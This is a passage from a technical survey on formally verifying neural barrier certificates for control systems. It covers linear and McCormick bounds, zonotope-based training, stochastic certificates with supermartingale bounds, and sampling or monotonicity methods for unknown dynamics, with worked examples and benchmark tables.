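The method also needs linear bounds on tanh, and one of the printed formulas for them is wrong. When the range of z includes both negative and positive values, the formula uses the tangent at the lower end of the range as the lower bound. For z from −0.5 to 3, that line reaches 2.29 at the upper end, where tanh is below 1. A line through the same point is valid if its slope is the smaller of the slopes of tanh at the two ends. The published proofs therefore depend on the released software using a correct line.

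Using these enclosures, the computation starts at the output layer and multiplies in one earlier layer at a time. Before each multiplication, it bounds both factors by linear functions of the same layer's inputs. The product of these functions would be quadratic, so another step has to make it linear again.

### McCormick relaxation

Suppose p lies between p₁ and p₂, and q between q₁ and q₂. Then (p₂ − p)(q − q₁) and (p − p₁)(q₂ − q) are both at least 0. Multiplying out gives two upper bounds on the product:

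pq ≤ q₁p + p₂q − p₂q₁ and pq ≤ q₂p + p₁q − p₁q₂.

Both are linear in p and q, and so is any weighted average of them. Two similar inequalities give lower bounds. The four inequalities are called McCormick relaxations, after a 1976 paper on global optimisation.

In the running example, take B = x² − 1 and the closed loop x' = −x on the interval from 0 to 1.2. The gradient p = 2x lies between 0 and 2.4, and the motion q = −x between −1.2 and 0. The two upper bounds on the Lie derivative are 2.88 − 4.8x and 0. The condition also contains B, which is at most 1.2x − 1 on this interval (the chord of the parabola). The sum depends on how the two bounds are weighted:

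| Upper bound on the Lie derivative | Upper bound on Lie derivative + B | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 + 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Equal weights | 0.44 − 1.2x | 0.44 |
| Weights ¼ and ¾ | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| True value | −x² − 1 | −1 |

With weights of ¼ and ¾, the terms in x cancel and the condition holds on the whole interval. Interval arithmetic does not account for this cancellation. Vertovec and colleagues use equal weights throughout, though they note that gradient descent could optimise them. Equal weights fail on the whole interval here, but they work if it is split at 0.6, with bounds of −0.64 and −1 on the two parts.

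The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN handles gradients more generally. As Li and colleagues describe, it adds the chain rule's operations to the network's computation graph, then bounds the extended graph like any other function. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider such gradient bounds too loose. Their tool LightCROWN, presented in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, tightens them using analytical properties of the activation function. In tests on a pendulum, a Dubins car and a planar quadrotor, it raised verification success rates to as much as 100%.

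### Enclosing the dynamics and refining the mesh

The dynamics also need linear bounds. Vertovec and colleagues take the first-order Taylor expansion of the dynamics around the centre of each region and add an interval that covers the remainder, computed from bounds on the second derivatives. For the steered car with a heading within 0.2 radians of the path, this replaces sin θ with θ plus an error of at most 0.004. Another McCormick relaxation then bounds the product of the gradient and the dynamics. The input enters the dynamics linearly, so the best value for each input is one of its two limits.

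The regions are simplices, shapes with n + 1 corners in n dimensions, such as triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function on a simplex takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so the verifier only has to evaluate its linear bounds there. If these values neither prove nor refute the condition, the verifier cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge and tries again. Boxes are more common, but the barrier condition couples the state variables, so cuts parallel to the axes tighten the bounds less. A graphics processor handles many simplices at once.

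### Six benchmarks

The tests cover six systems, four of which have no control input:

- Darboux has two states and an unsafe region bounded by a parabola.
- Barrier 2 has two states, with an exponential and a squared sine in its dynamics.
- Barrier 3 has two states and must avoid a disc and an L-shaped obstacle.
- Barrier 4 is an aircraft with three states that flies around an obstacle.
- 2D-Control has two states and two inputs, and must avoid a disc.
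- Cart-Pole has four states and one input, the force on a cart that carries a pole.

Vertovec and colleagues used tanh networks because these gave the largest invariant sets. They ran the tests on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory and proved the condition on the whole region in every case. The table lists the six cases by certificate network.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time (s) | dReal (s) |
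|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 | – |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | – |

dReal has no times in the last two rows, presumably because those are the systems with inputs. For the first two networks, linear bounds were over 300 times faster than dReal on the same certificates.

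Network size and the number of regions affect verification time separately. The 128-256-128 network has about 15 times as many weights as a 64-64 network, and the verifier checked about 60 regions per second instead of 600 to 1,400. But the larger network needed fewer than 10,000 regions, while the slowest case, which had one of the smaller networks, needed 3 million. The slowest case was probably Cart-Pole, the only system with four states.

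The conditions apply only inside a fixed box of states, and they don't require B to be positive on the edge of that box. To be safe in Cart-Pole, the cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre, but the conditions alone guarantee this only while the pole stays within 30 degrees of upright and both speeds stay within their limits.

### Constant gradient bounds for ReLU certificates

A year earlier, Hu and colleagues used linear bounds on the dynamics in a similar way, but for ReLU certificates. A ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, so each entry of ∇B lies between two constants. Multiplying these constants by the linear bounds on the dynamics gives a piecewise-linear function of the state, so McCormick relaxation isn't needed. This function is a small ReLU network, which an ordinary network verifier can bound.

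Their worked example is a point with position x₁, speed x₂ and acceleration u between −1 and 1. The certificate is

B = ReLU(√2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(√2x₁ − x₂) − 0.05,

on the box with x₁ from −0.1 to 0 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. On the whole box, the second entry of the gradient can be anything from −1 to 1, so no single input appears to work everywhere. Cutting the box at x₂ = 0 switches off the second neuron in the upper half. Further cuts isolate the states there where B is close to 0, and at these the first neuron is certainly active. The gradient is then exactly (√2, 1), and with u = −1, B changes at the rate √2x₂ − 1, which is at most −0.85.

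For a ReLU network, the bounds become exact once every neuron is known to be active or inactive throughout the box, but an undecided neuron has a slope range of 0 to 1 however small the box is. Smooth networks take more computation per region, but they have no kink where the slope range stops shrinking. A tanh neuron's slope range shrinks in proportion to the width of the box, and the gap between its two linear bounds shrinks with the square of the width.

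Hu and colleagues covered the boundary of each certificate with boxes from a grid of 20 cells per state variable, then measured the share of boxes on which they could prove the condition within a limited number of splits. The ranges below cover two training methods and three values of the constant that multiplies B in the condition.

| System | States | Hu and colleagues | Interval bounds with splitting |
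|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 3 | 70–78% | 45–75% |
| Point robot | 4 | 39–40% | 32–39% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 34–48% | 29–35% |

A certificate is proved only when every box is proved, so none of these runs established safety. The unproved boxes may contain real violations, or their bounds may just be too loose. When Hu and colleagues removed the limit on splitting for the Dubins car, they reached 100% with all three network sizes for one combination of training setting and constant. On the largest network, interval bounds were sometimes faster because each box took less computation.

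### Training on whole sets

All these methods verify a finished network. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead build the bounds into their training loss, which they compute over sets of states represented as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any weight between −1 and 1. In one dimension it is an interval, and in two it is a polygon symmetric about its centre. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. At a nonlinear layer, the method uses a linear approximation and adds new weighted vectors to cover the error.

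The loss has three parts, where ε is a small positive constant:

- for the initial states, the upper bound on B, or 0 if that bound is negative;
- for the unsafe states, ε minus the lower bound on B, or 0 if that is negative;
- for each piece of a set enclosing the zero level set, ε plus the upper bound on the Lie derivative, or 0 if that is negative.

No part of the loss can be negative, so if the total is 0, every part is 0 and all three barrier conditions hold. If the loss is positive, the conditions may or may not hold.

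The third part needs an enclosure of the states where B = 0, and the method recomputes this enclosure after every weight update. To do so, it repeatedly splits the state space, discards pieces where B cannot be 0, and trims the rest. Trimming works because the output zonotope still contains the weights that describe the input.

In the running example, let x = 1 + β with β from −1 to 1, so x ranges from 0 to 2. Then x² − 1 = 2β + β². Since β² lies between 0 and 1, the method can replace β² with 0.5 + 0.5γ, where γ is a new weight from −1 to 1. B can be 0 only if 2β + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which limits β to between −0.5 and 0, and x to between 0.5 and 1. Repeating the step on this smaller interval leaves only x = 1, the true boundary point.

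On each remaining piece, a backward pass through the layers encloses the gradient, using zonotopes to enclose the slopes of the activation function. For nonlinear systems, interval arithmetic encloses the dynamics. The product of the gradient and dynamics enclosures bounds the Lie derivative.

### How depth and splitting affect training

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested how training depends on the network and on the effort spent enclosing the zero level set. The table shows the share of ten runs that reached a loss of 0 and the mean time in seconds.

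| System | Certificate | 1 round, 8 splits | 2 rounds, 4 splits | 2 rounds, 8 splits | 4 rounds, 2 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 4 states | linear function | 100% (0.6) | 100% (0.9) | 100% (0.6) | 100% (1.3) |
| | 1 hidden layer of 8 | 40% (47) | 60% (232) | 90% (48) | 80% (362) |
| | 2 hidden layers of 5 | 40% (99) | 30% (309) | 30% (146) | 50% (440) |
| Polynomial, 3 states | linear function | 20% (5.9) | 60% (4.5) | 50% (5.1) | 50% (7.2) |
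| | 1 hidden layer of 8 | 0% | 80% (4.9) | 100% (1.2) | 100% (5.6) |
| | 2 hidden layers of 5 | 0% | 70% (15) | 80% (19) | 40% (32) |
| Exponential, 2 states | linear function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 1 hidden layer of 8 | 0% | 0% | 60% (8.8) | 60% (12) |
| | 2 hidden layers of 5 | 0% | 0% | 90% (12) | 40% (14) |

On the linear system, where a linear certificate was enough, extra layers only did harm. On the exponential system, they helped only when the enclosure was fine enough. Two rounds of eight splits worked best overall, and that setting split along only two state variables, even for the system with four. This probably explains why the network with one hidden layer took 48 seconds on the four-variable system with that setting, compared with 232 seconds with two rounds of four splits along all four variables.

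In the main experiments, training reached a loss of 0 in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks, with settings chosen separately for each benchmark. The benchmarks have up to nine state variables, but every certificate for a system with four or more is a linear function. A linear function has a constant gradient and a flat zero level set, so bounding the gradient is trivial. All the networks with hidden layers are for systems with two or three state variables.

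### What remains exponential in the state dimension

Kranzlmüller and colleagues show that the time for one training step is polynomial in the size of the network and proportional to the number of pieces in the enclosure. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the dimension n, because the zero level set is a surface of dimension n − 1, and covering it with pieces of width h takes roughly (1/h)ⁿ⁻¹ of them. Cutting along only two variables avoids this growth, but the pieces stay wide in every other direction, which can be a problem unless the boundary is flat.

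A fixed grid has the same problem before any bounding starts. With 20 cells per variable, the search for the boundary covers 8,000 cells for the Dubins car and 64 million for the quadrotor. Vertovec and colleagues instead use simplices that stay large where the condition holds easily and shrink where the condition or B is close to 0. But even the starting mesh can be large in high dimensions, because a common way of cutting a box into simplices produces 24 in four dimensions and 720 in six.

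Linear bounds slow the growth in the number of regions. The error of an interval bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the region, while the error of a linear bound on a smooth function shrinks with the square of the width. If the condition holds with a margin 100 times smaller, regions must be 100 times narrower with interval bounds but only 10 times narrower with linear bounds. Along the boundary of a six-state system, interval bounds then require 10 billion times as many regions, and linear bounds 100,000 times as many.

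## Noisy systems: certificates that bound the probability of failure

In discrete time, the proof for the running example tolerates an error of up to 0.1 in each step. Now suppose the next state is 0.9x + v, where the error v is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Errors of any size are then possible, so no bounded set is invariant. Given unlimited time, the system reaches the unsafe states |x| ≥ 2 with probability 1. A certificate can therefore only bound the probability that this happens within a given number of steps.

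### From expected growth to a probability

A stochastic barrier certificate is a function B with two constants, η and β, such that

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every state x;
2. B(x) ≤ η at every initial state;
3. B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state;
4. from every safe state x, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(x) + β.

The threshold for unsafe states is now 1 instead of 0, and B may rise by up to β per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is then at most η + βN. This bound goes back to Harold Kushner's 1967 work on stochastic stability.

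To prove the bound, we stop the system at the first unsafe state it reaches and define M as B(x) plus β times the number of steps left. In each step the expected value of B rises by at most β and the other term falls by β, so M never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a level a > 0 is at most its expected starting value divided by a. For example, a gambler who starts with 10 cents and has no advantage has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching a dollar. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) uses the inequality for the same purpose. M starts at η + βN or less and is at least 1 at any unsafe state, which gives the bound.

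For the noisy example, take B = x²/4. It is at least 1 on the unsafe states and at most 0.0625 on the initial ones. The expected value of (0.9x + v)² is 0.81x² + 0.01, so B rises on average by (0.01 − 0.19x²)/4, which is at most 0.0025. Higher powers do better, because they are flatter near the centre and steeper near the edge:

| B | η | β | Failure within 10 steps | Within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
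| x²/4 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | at most 8.75% | at most 31% |
| x⁴/16 | 0.0039 | 0.00013 | at most 0.52% | at most 1.7% |
| x⁶/64 | 0.00024 | 0.000019 | at most 0.043% | at most 0.21% |

All these bounds are valid but very loose, since the actual probability of failure within 10 steps is below 10⁻¹⁵. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, attribute part of the looseness to how the usual conditions treat unsafe states. A dynamic-programming recursion gives the exact probability, and the usual conditions bound its solution from above, but they are stricter on unsafe states than necessary. For example, the function x²/4 equals 4 at x = 4, so it counts a jump there as four failures. Chen and colleagues propose conditions that give tighter bounds, and *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*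 (2026) continues this work.

### When the dynamics are a neural network

In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) studied systems whose next state is the output of a neural network plus Gaussian noise. The network can model the plant alone or the plant with its controller.

One method divides the safe set into small regions and uses bound propagation to find two linear functions that bound the network's output on each region. It then replaces the output with a variable y that can take any value between those functions. If B is a polynomial, the expected value of B(y + v) is a polynomial in y, because the averages of v², v⁴ and other powers of the noise v are known constants. A sum-of-squares program can therefore search for the B that minimises η + βN. The expectation is exact, so the main source of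 error is the gap between the linear bounds and the network.

The table shows some of their results with polynomials of degree 4, using the finest division they tried for each network.

| System | States | Hidden layers × neurons | Regions | β | Proved probability of safety | Time (min) | With added control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.4 | – |
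| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.458 | 0.492 | 6.3 | 0.951 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.385 | 0.599 | 225 | 0.985 |
| Husky robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.415 | 0.384 | 401 | 0.951 |
| Husky robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 1.00 | 0 | 171 | 0.951 |
| Acrobot (double pendulum) | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0.863 | 0.088 | 26 | 0.951 |

Mazouz and colleagues do not state the number of steps, N, but their results fit only N = 1. With two steps, the cart-pole's β of 0.385 would make the lower bound on the probability of safety at most 0.23, but they report 0.599. So without added control, most of these certificates guarantee little over even the next few steps. Using finer regions improves the bound but takes longer. Going from 960 to 3,840 regions raised the cart-pole's bound from 0.375 to 0.599 and the computation time from 18 minutes to nearly four hours.

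The last column comes from a second method, which adds a constant control input in each region where B might rise too much, to steer the system towards the minimum of B. This reduced β to 10⁻⁶ in every case shown, so 1,000 steps would add only 0.001 to the failure bound. The argument that this input is the best choice wrongly assumes that every sum-of-squares polynomial is convex. For example, (x² − 1)² has two separate minima. The guarantee still holds because the method recomputes β with the chosen inputs.

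### When the certificate is a neural network

In the same year, Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, made B itself a network, with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons. Their training loss combines penalties for violated conditions with the failure bound itself, and evaluates both over small boxes around the samples. Branch and bound then checks the finished network. They compared the proved probability of staying safe for 10 steps with the sum-of-squares method:

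| Certificate | Linear, 2 states | Polynomial, 2 states | Dubins car, 3 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.691 | 0 | – |
| Polynomial, degree 8 | 0.975 | 0.233 | – |
| Best polynomial, up to degree 15 | 0.99976 | 0.681 | – |
| Neural network | 0.99997 | 0.992 | 0.870 |

The network's advantage is largest on the polynomial system, where the unsafe set has separate pieces that a polynomial of moderate degree cannot match closely. On the linear system the gain is tiny, and the network took a few hours while the polynomial took minutes.

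The car's 0.87 safety bound is weaker than it seems. The car starts 0.95 units from the centre, moves 0.1 units per step and initially drives parallel to the nearest unsafe strip, which begins 1.9 units from the centre. It cannot reach the strip in ten steps, whatever the noise does to the steering, so the true probability of reaching an unsafe position is 0, whereas the certificate only guarantees that it is at most 13%.

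### Bounding an expectation soundly

If B is a neural network, its expected value after one step usually has no closed-form formula. Averaging B over random samples of the noise gives a good estimate, and Mathiesen and colleagues use 500 samples in training. But a proof needs an upper bound on the expected value, and the estimate can be too low.

The usual method cuts the possible noise values into cells. For each cell, the verifier finds an upper bound on B after the step and multiplies it by the probability of the cell. It then adds up the results. The bound on a cell can be a constant or a linear function of the state and the noise. A linear bound also requires the average of the noise over the cell, which has a formula for Gaussian and uniform noise.

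In the example with B = x²/4, the exact β is 0.0025. With cells one standard deviation wide, linear bounds give 0.0029 and constant bounds give about 0.006. The failure bound contains βN, so these differences are multiplied by the number of steps N. Over 100 steps, the failure bound is 31% with the exact β, 35% with linear bounds, and about two thirds with constant bounds.

This is often the weakest step of the proof, because a small excess in β is added again at every time step and reducing it takes a lot of computation. Each region of states needs a separate bound for every noise cell, so with 10 cells per noise variable, three noise variables require 1,000 bounds per region. In all three of Mathiesen and colleagues' benchmarks, the noise acts on only one state variable.

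When the range of Gaussian noise is divided into cells, the outermost cells are infinite, and B may have no finite bound on them. Mathiesen and colleagues avoid these cells by setting B to 0 outside the region under study, so the bound does not count runs that jump out of the region without first landing on an unsafe state inside it. A system that jumped out from every safe state would get β = 0. Setting B to 1 outside the region would count such runs as failures and still keep B bounded.

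### Failure at any time

Some systems have a positive probability of staying safe forever despite unbounded noise, for example because they stop at a goal. For these systems, a certificate with β = 0 guarantees that the probability of ever failing from x is at most B(x).

Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, train such certificates in a CEGIS loop. They derive an exact formula for the expected value and check it with Z3, which avoids the slack that noise cells introduce. This works because their benchmarks are short programs, most of which draw from a few discrete outcomes. The networks are correspondingly small, with one to four neurons per layer and at most two hidden layers. Four of the 17 benchmarks had no linear certificate, and for these the networks gave failure bounds of 4% to 12%. The networks' bounds were tighter than the linear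 ones on six other benchmarks and slightly looser on the seven simplest. Checking took between 1 and 85 seconds.

In one benchmark, a robot on a line starts at x = 10 and moves 2 back or 1 forward with equal probability. It stops once x is negative and fails if x exceeds 100. The best linear certificate bounds the probability of failure by 9.9%, and a network with three neurons bounds it by 2.7%. The robot drifts away from the danger on average, and B = φ^(x − 100), where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio, is a better certificate. Since φ/2 + 1/(2φ²) = 1, each step leaves the expected value of B unchanged, so the probability of failure is at most B's value at x = 10, about 10⁻¹⁹.

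A ReLU network with a few neurons cannot closely fit a function that stays near 0 over most of its domain and then rises steeply. But the function's logarithm is the straight line 0.48(x − 100).

### Probabilities close to 1

The standard way to prove that, with probability at least ρ, a system reaches a goal without first touching an unsafe state is to find a certificate, a positive function V. It must be at most 1 on initial states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) on unsafe ones, and its expected value must fall by some fixed amount in each step until the system reaches the goal. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of V.

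For ρ = 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 on the initial states to a million on the unsafe states. If these are 1.5 apart, as in the running example, V's Lipschitz constant is at least 667,000. The verifier checks V at grid points and uses the Lipschitz constant to bound how much V can change between them, so the grid has to be extremely fine. U = log V only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 9.2.

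The condition on each step becomes

log E[exp U(next state)] ≤ U(x) − ε, for some ε > 0.

To allow for changes between grid points, the test now multiplies V by a factor close to 1 instead of subtracting a fixed amount. In a worked example with ρ = 99.99%, V is 148 at a grid point, and the new test requires its expected value after the step to be below 145.5. The old test would require a value below −51.6, which is impossible for a positive function. To raise that limit to 145.5, the old test would need a grid over 60 times finer in each direction.

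Badings and colleagues also compute tighter bounds on Lipschitz constants. Multiplying one norm per layer ignores how much each neuron affects the next layer, so they use weighted norms that count neurons with less effect less heavily. They also write ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 part is linear, so they can multiply neighbouring weight matrices before taking the norm, which lets positive and negative weights cancel. For a small network in their paper, the ordinary bound is 10, weighting reduces it to 6, and the two techniques together give 4, the true Lipschitz constant.

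The table shows average times in seconds to train and verify a certificate for networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The last column gives the times without either improvement.

| System | States | ρ = 90% | ρ = 99.99% | ρ = 99.9999% | Old method, ρ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 50 | 51 | 42 | 89 |
| Linear, harder layout | 2 | 109 | 138 | 175 | – |
| Pendulum | 2 | 71 | 107 | 137 | – |
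| Collision avoidance | 2 | 68 | 122 | 137 | – |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 453 | 509 | 454 | – |
| Planar robot | 3 | 319 | 400 | – | – |

A dash means that at least three of ten runs exceeded 30 minutes. A higher probability now adds little time, but another state variable still adds a lot. In a preliminary test with four state variables, only five of ten runs succeeded at 99.99% within 90 minutes. The loop also adjusts the controller while it trains the certificate, so the guarantee applies to the adjusted controller.

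To bound the expectation, the method assumes that the noise is bounded, divides its range into cells, and uses constant bounds in each cell. This step needs more care under the logarithmic condition, because rare, large disturbances contribute far more to the expectation of exp U than to that of U.

Every bound in this section also depends on the assumed distribution of the noise. If the pushes in the running example had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, β for x²/4 would be four times as large and the 10-step failure bound would rise from 8.75% to 16.25%. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) addresses the case where the distribution is unknown.

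## Unknown or changing dynamics: certificates from simulator queries

When a system's equations are unknown, a verifier can't bound them or pass them to a solver, but it can still query a simulator, which takes a state and an input and returns the next state. Each query tests a single state, so a proof also needs knowledge about the states between those tested. That knowledge can be a limit on how fast the system's response varies, a list of the terms in its equations, or an ordering of states that its motion preserves.

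### A margin at every sample

If a barrier condition has the form g(x) ≤ 0 and g has Lipschitz constant L, then g changes by at most L·r over a distance r. A sample where g ≤ −L·r therefore proves the condition throughout the ball of radius r around it. If finitely many such balls cover the region, the queries at their centers prove the condition everywhere in it.

The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six, and querying the simulator at all 10¹² would take about 12 days at a million queries per second. The margin must also grow, because at the same spacing the centre of a grid cell lies further from its corners in higher dimensions. Six dimensions require 1.7 times the margin that two require.

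Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, build the margin into training, so that no separate verification is necessary. They train a certificate B, a controller and a number η together. At the grid points, B must be at most η on initial states and at least −η plus a small constant on unsafe ones, and it must change by at most η in each step. The certificate is valid everywhere if

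L·r + η ≤ 0,

where r is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. For the step condition, L is L_B(L_x + L_u·L_k + 1). Here L_B and L_k are the constants of the certificate and the controller, and L_x and L_u describe how strongly the plant responds to changes in state and input. The user fixes L_B and L_k in advance, and a penalty on the weights keeps both networks within these limits.

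The paper's test case is an inverted pendulum with two state variables, a certificate with 20 neurons and a controller with 5. With r = 0.00016 and L = 4.64, the margin had to be at least 0.00074, and training reached 0.00076 (η = −0.00076). The paper prints L as 4.2, but its own formula gives 4.64, and the condition holds with either value. Successful runs took 15 minutes on average. Even for two variables, a grid this fine has about 48 million points.

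The step condition cannot hold with a negative η at an equilibrium, because B cannot fall where the system stands still. The problem affects every safe system on a bounded region, since a continuous B cannot fall by a fixed amount forever, though Anand and Zamani describe it as a problem in some cases. They suggest removing a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the training data, which leaves the states there unchecked.

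One more query can cover a gap in the data. In the running example, where the next state is 0.9x and B = |x| − 1, suppose the data omit all states with |x| < 0.1. A query at 0 returns 0, where B is −1. By the Lipschitz constants, B is then at most −0.91 after a step from any omitted state.

For continuous-time systems with noise, the barrier condition also contains first and second derivatives of B. *Learning a formally verified control barrier function* therefore bounds the Lipschitz constants of the network, its Jacobian and its Hessian during training.

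### When L is an estimate

The Lipschitz constants of the two networks follow from their weights, but the plant's constants, L_x and L_u, cannot be derived this way because its dynamics are unknown. Anand and Zamani assume that L_x and L_u are given and suggest estimating them from data otherwise. To estimate a constant, one computes the slopes between pairs of nearby samples, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the steepest slopes, and uses the distribution's finite upper endpoint as the Lipschitz constant.

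With an estimated Lipschitz constant, the certificate is no longer a proof, because the samples may miss the steepest part of the function. In the running example, the controller with a narrow spike between x = 0.30 and x = 0.31 makes the system unsafe. If we draw 100 pairs of nearby points at random between −3 and 3, there is an 85% chance that all of them miss the spike. Every measured slope is then 0.9, although the true constant is about 401, so the Lipschitz argument certifies an unsafe system.

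### Statistical guarantees from random samples

Scenario methods, which go back to work by Calafiore and Campi, draw states at random and give a probabilistic guarantee instead. Suppose a fixed candidate passes N independent tests. If it violated the condition on more than a share ε of the states, the chance of passing every test would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ. After 1,000 passes, we can therefore be more than 99.99% confident that violations occupy less than 1% of the region. The calculation does not depend on the number of state variables or a Lipschitz constant. The tests must use fresh samples, since a candidate usually fits the data it was trained on.

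This is a weaker statement than safety, because a trajectory can run into the remaining 1%. For example, the system with the spiked controller is unsafe, even though it violates the step condition at only about 0.1% of the states between −3 and 3. It would pass 1,000 random tests about one time in three, and the conclusion that violations occupy less than 1% of those states would still be true.

A Lipschitz constant can close this gap if violations take up less of the state space than a single grid cell, because every cell then contains a state that passes. In six dimensions with 100 cells per axis, one cell is 10⁻¹² of the state space, and proving that violations take up less than that with the same confidence takes about 10¹³ samples, so the number of samples again grows exponentially with dimension. Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues (2023) obtain safety guarantees with a chosen confidence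 for an unknown room-temperature system, a jet-engine compressor and a DC motor, all small systems.

### Known terms with unknown coefficients

When an engineer knows which terms the equations contain but not their coefficients, *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers an exact model from one trajectory. Suppose the next state is ax + bx³ and the simulator produces the states 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405. The two steps between them give two linear equations, whose only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0. An SMT solver can then check a neural certificate for all states, as FOSSIL does.

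The data must be free of noise and varied enough to determine every coefficient. The list must include every term in the true dynamics, though it may also include irrelevant ones. More samples cannot make up for a missing term, but they may reveal that the model does not fit.

### Systems that preserve an order

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) needs neither equations nor Lipschitz constants if the system is monotone. A system is monotone if increasing any coordinate of the state or input never decreases any coordinate of the next state. The unsafe set must also be closed upwards, meaning that increasing any coordinate of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe.

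Their two-dimensional example is a road with two segments, whose traffic densities x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 50. In each step, the densities change by half the difference between inflow and outflow:

- 8.3 units flow into the first segment;
- the flow between the segments is the smaller of 10(1 − e^(−0.1x₁)), the demand, and 10(1 − (x₂/50)³), the free capacity ahead;
- 10(1 − e^(−0.1x₂)) flows out of the second segment.

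Both densities start at 10 or less, and the road is unsafe if either exceeds 40. The system is monotone because adding cars to either segment never leaves fewer cars on any segment one step later.

From (25, 25), the next state is about (24.78, 24.79). Every state with both densities at most 25 lies below (25, 25), so its next state lies below (24.78, 24.79). One query therefore proves that the square from 0 to 25 is invariant.

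Alavi and colleagues generalise this to a test on the corners of cells. They require B to be monotone too, so that B never falls when a density rises. For each cell, there are two cases:

1. If B is positive at the lower corner, it is positive on the whole cell. The cell lies outside the invariant set and needs no step check.
2. Otherwise, B must be at most 0 after a step from the upper corner. It is then at most 0 after a step from any state in the cell.

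For the road, we can use B = max(x₁, x₂) − 24.9 and three cells: the square up to 25, and one strip for each density above 25. B is 0.1 at the strips' lower corners, (25, 0) and (0, 25), so neither strip needs a step check. After a step from the square's upper corner, B is about −0.11. The initiation check needs B only at the upper corner of the initial square, and the safety check needs it only at the lower corners of the unsafe strips.

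Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system with an upward-closed unsafe set is safe exactly when a monotone certificate exists, so requiring B to be monotone excludes no safe system of this kind. For a safe system, one such certificate is −1 on every reachable state and every state below one, and 1 elsewhere. No step leaves the set where it is −1, because a state below a reachable state moves to a state below the next reachable one. This set also contains no unsafe state, since any reachable state above an unsafe state would also be unsafe. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find a certificate or that a coarse set of cells is enough to prove it.

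Poorly placed cells can make the one-step test fail. If one cell covers the whole safe square up to 40, its upper corner moves in one step to about (41.7, 37.5), which is unsafe. Alavi and colleagues handle this with K-induction, which requires B to be at most 0 at the next state only if it was at most 0 at the last K states. B must also be at most 0 at the first K states of every trajectory that starts in the initial set. With K = 100, four cells were enough and training took 0.05 seconds, because traffic starting at (40, 40) has cleared after 100 steps.

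With K = 1, the refinement procedure needed 103,000 cells. But three cells suffice when the cut is at 25, so most of the 103,000 come from splitting at random positions.

### What the large benchmarks measure

For high-dimensional systems, Alavi and colleagues designed a network that takes the minimum of several branches. Each branch applies an increasing function to the largest of several weighted sums with non-negative weights. Two other monotone architectures found no certificate within 12 hours on the two systems where they compared them. A selection of results:

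| System | States | K | Samples | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
| Populations (Lotka–Volterra) | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 |
| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | about 14,100 |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 |
| Oscillators, power-grid network | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 |

For n state variables, every sample count in the table equals n + 3K + 1. This matches one corner for each of the n strips that make up the unsafe set, plus three simulated trajectories. The corners need no simulation, so the method uses the simulator very little.

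Some of these problems are easier than their size suggests. In the freeway model, if all 1,000 densities are 20 and the inflow is at its maximum of 7.5, about 11.3 units flow between neighbouring segments, so the first density falls to 18.1 and the others stay at 20. This single query proves that the densities never exceed 20 if they start at 5 or less.

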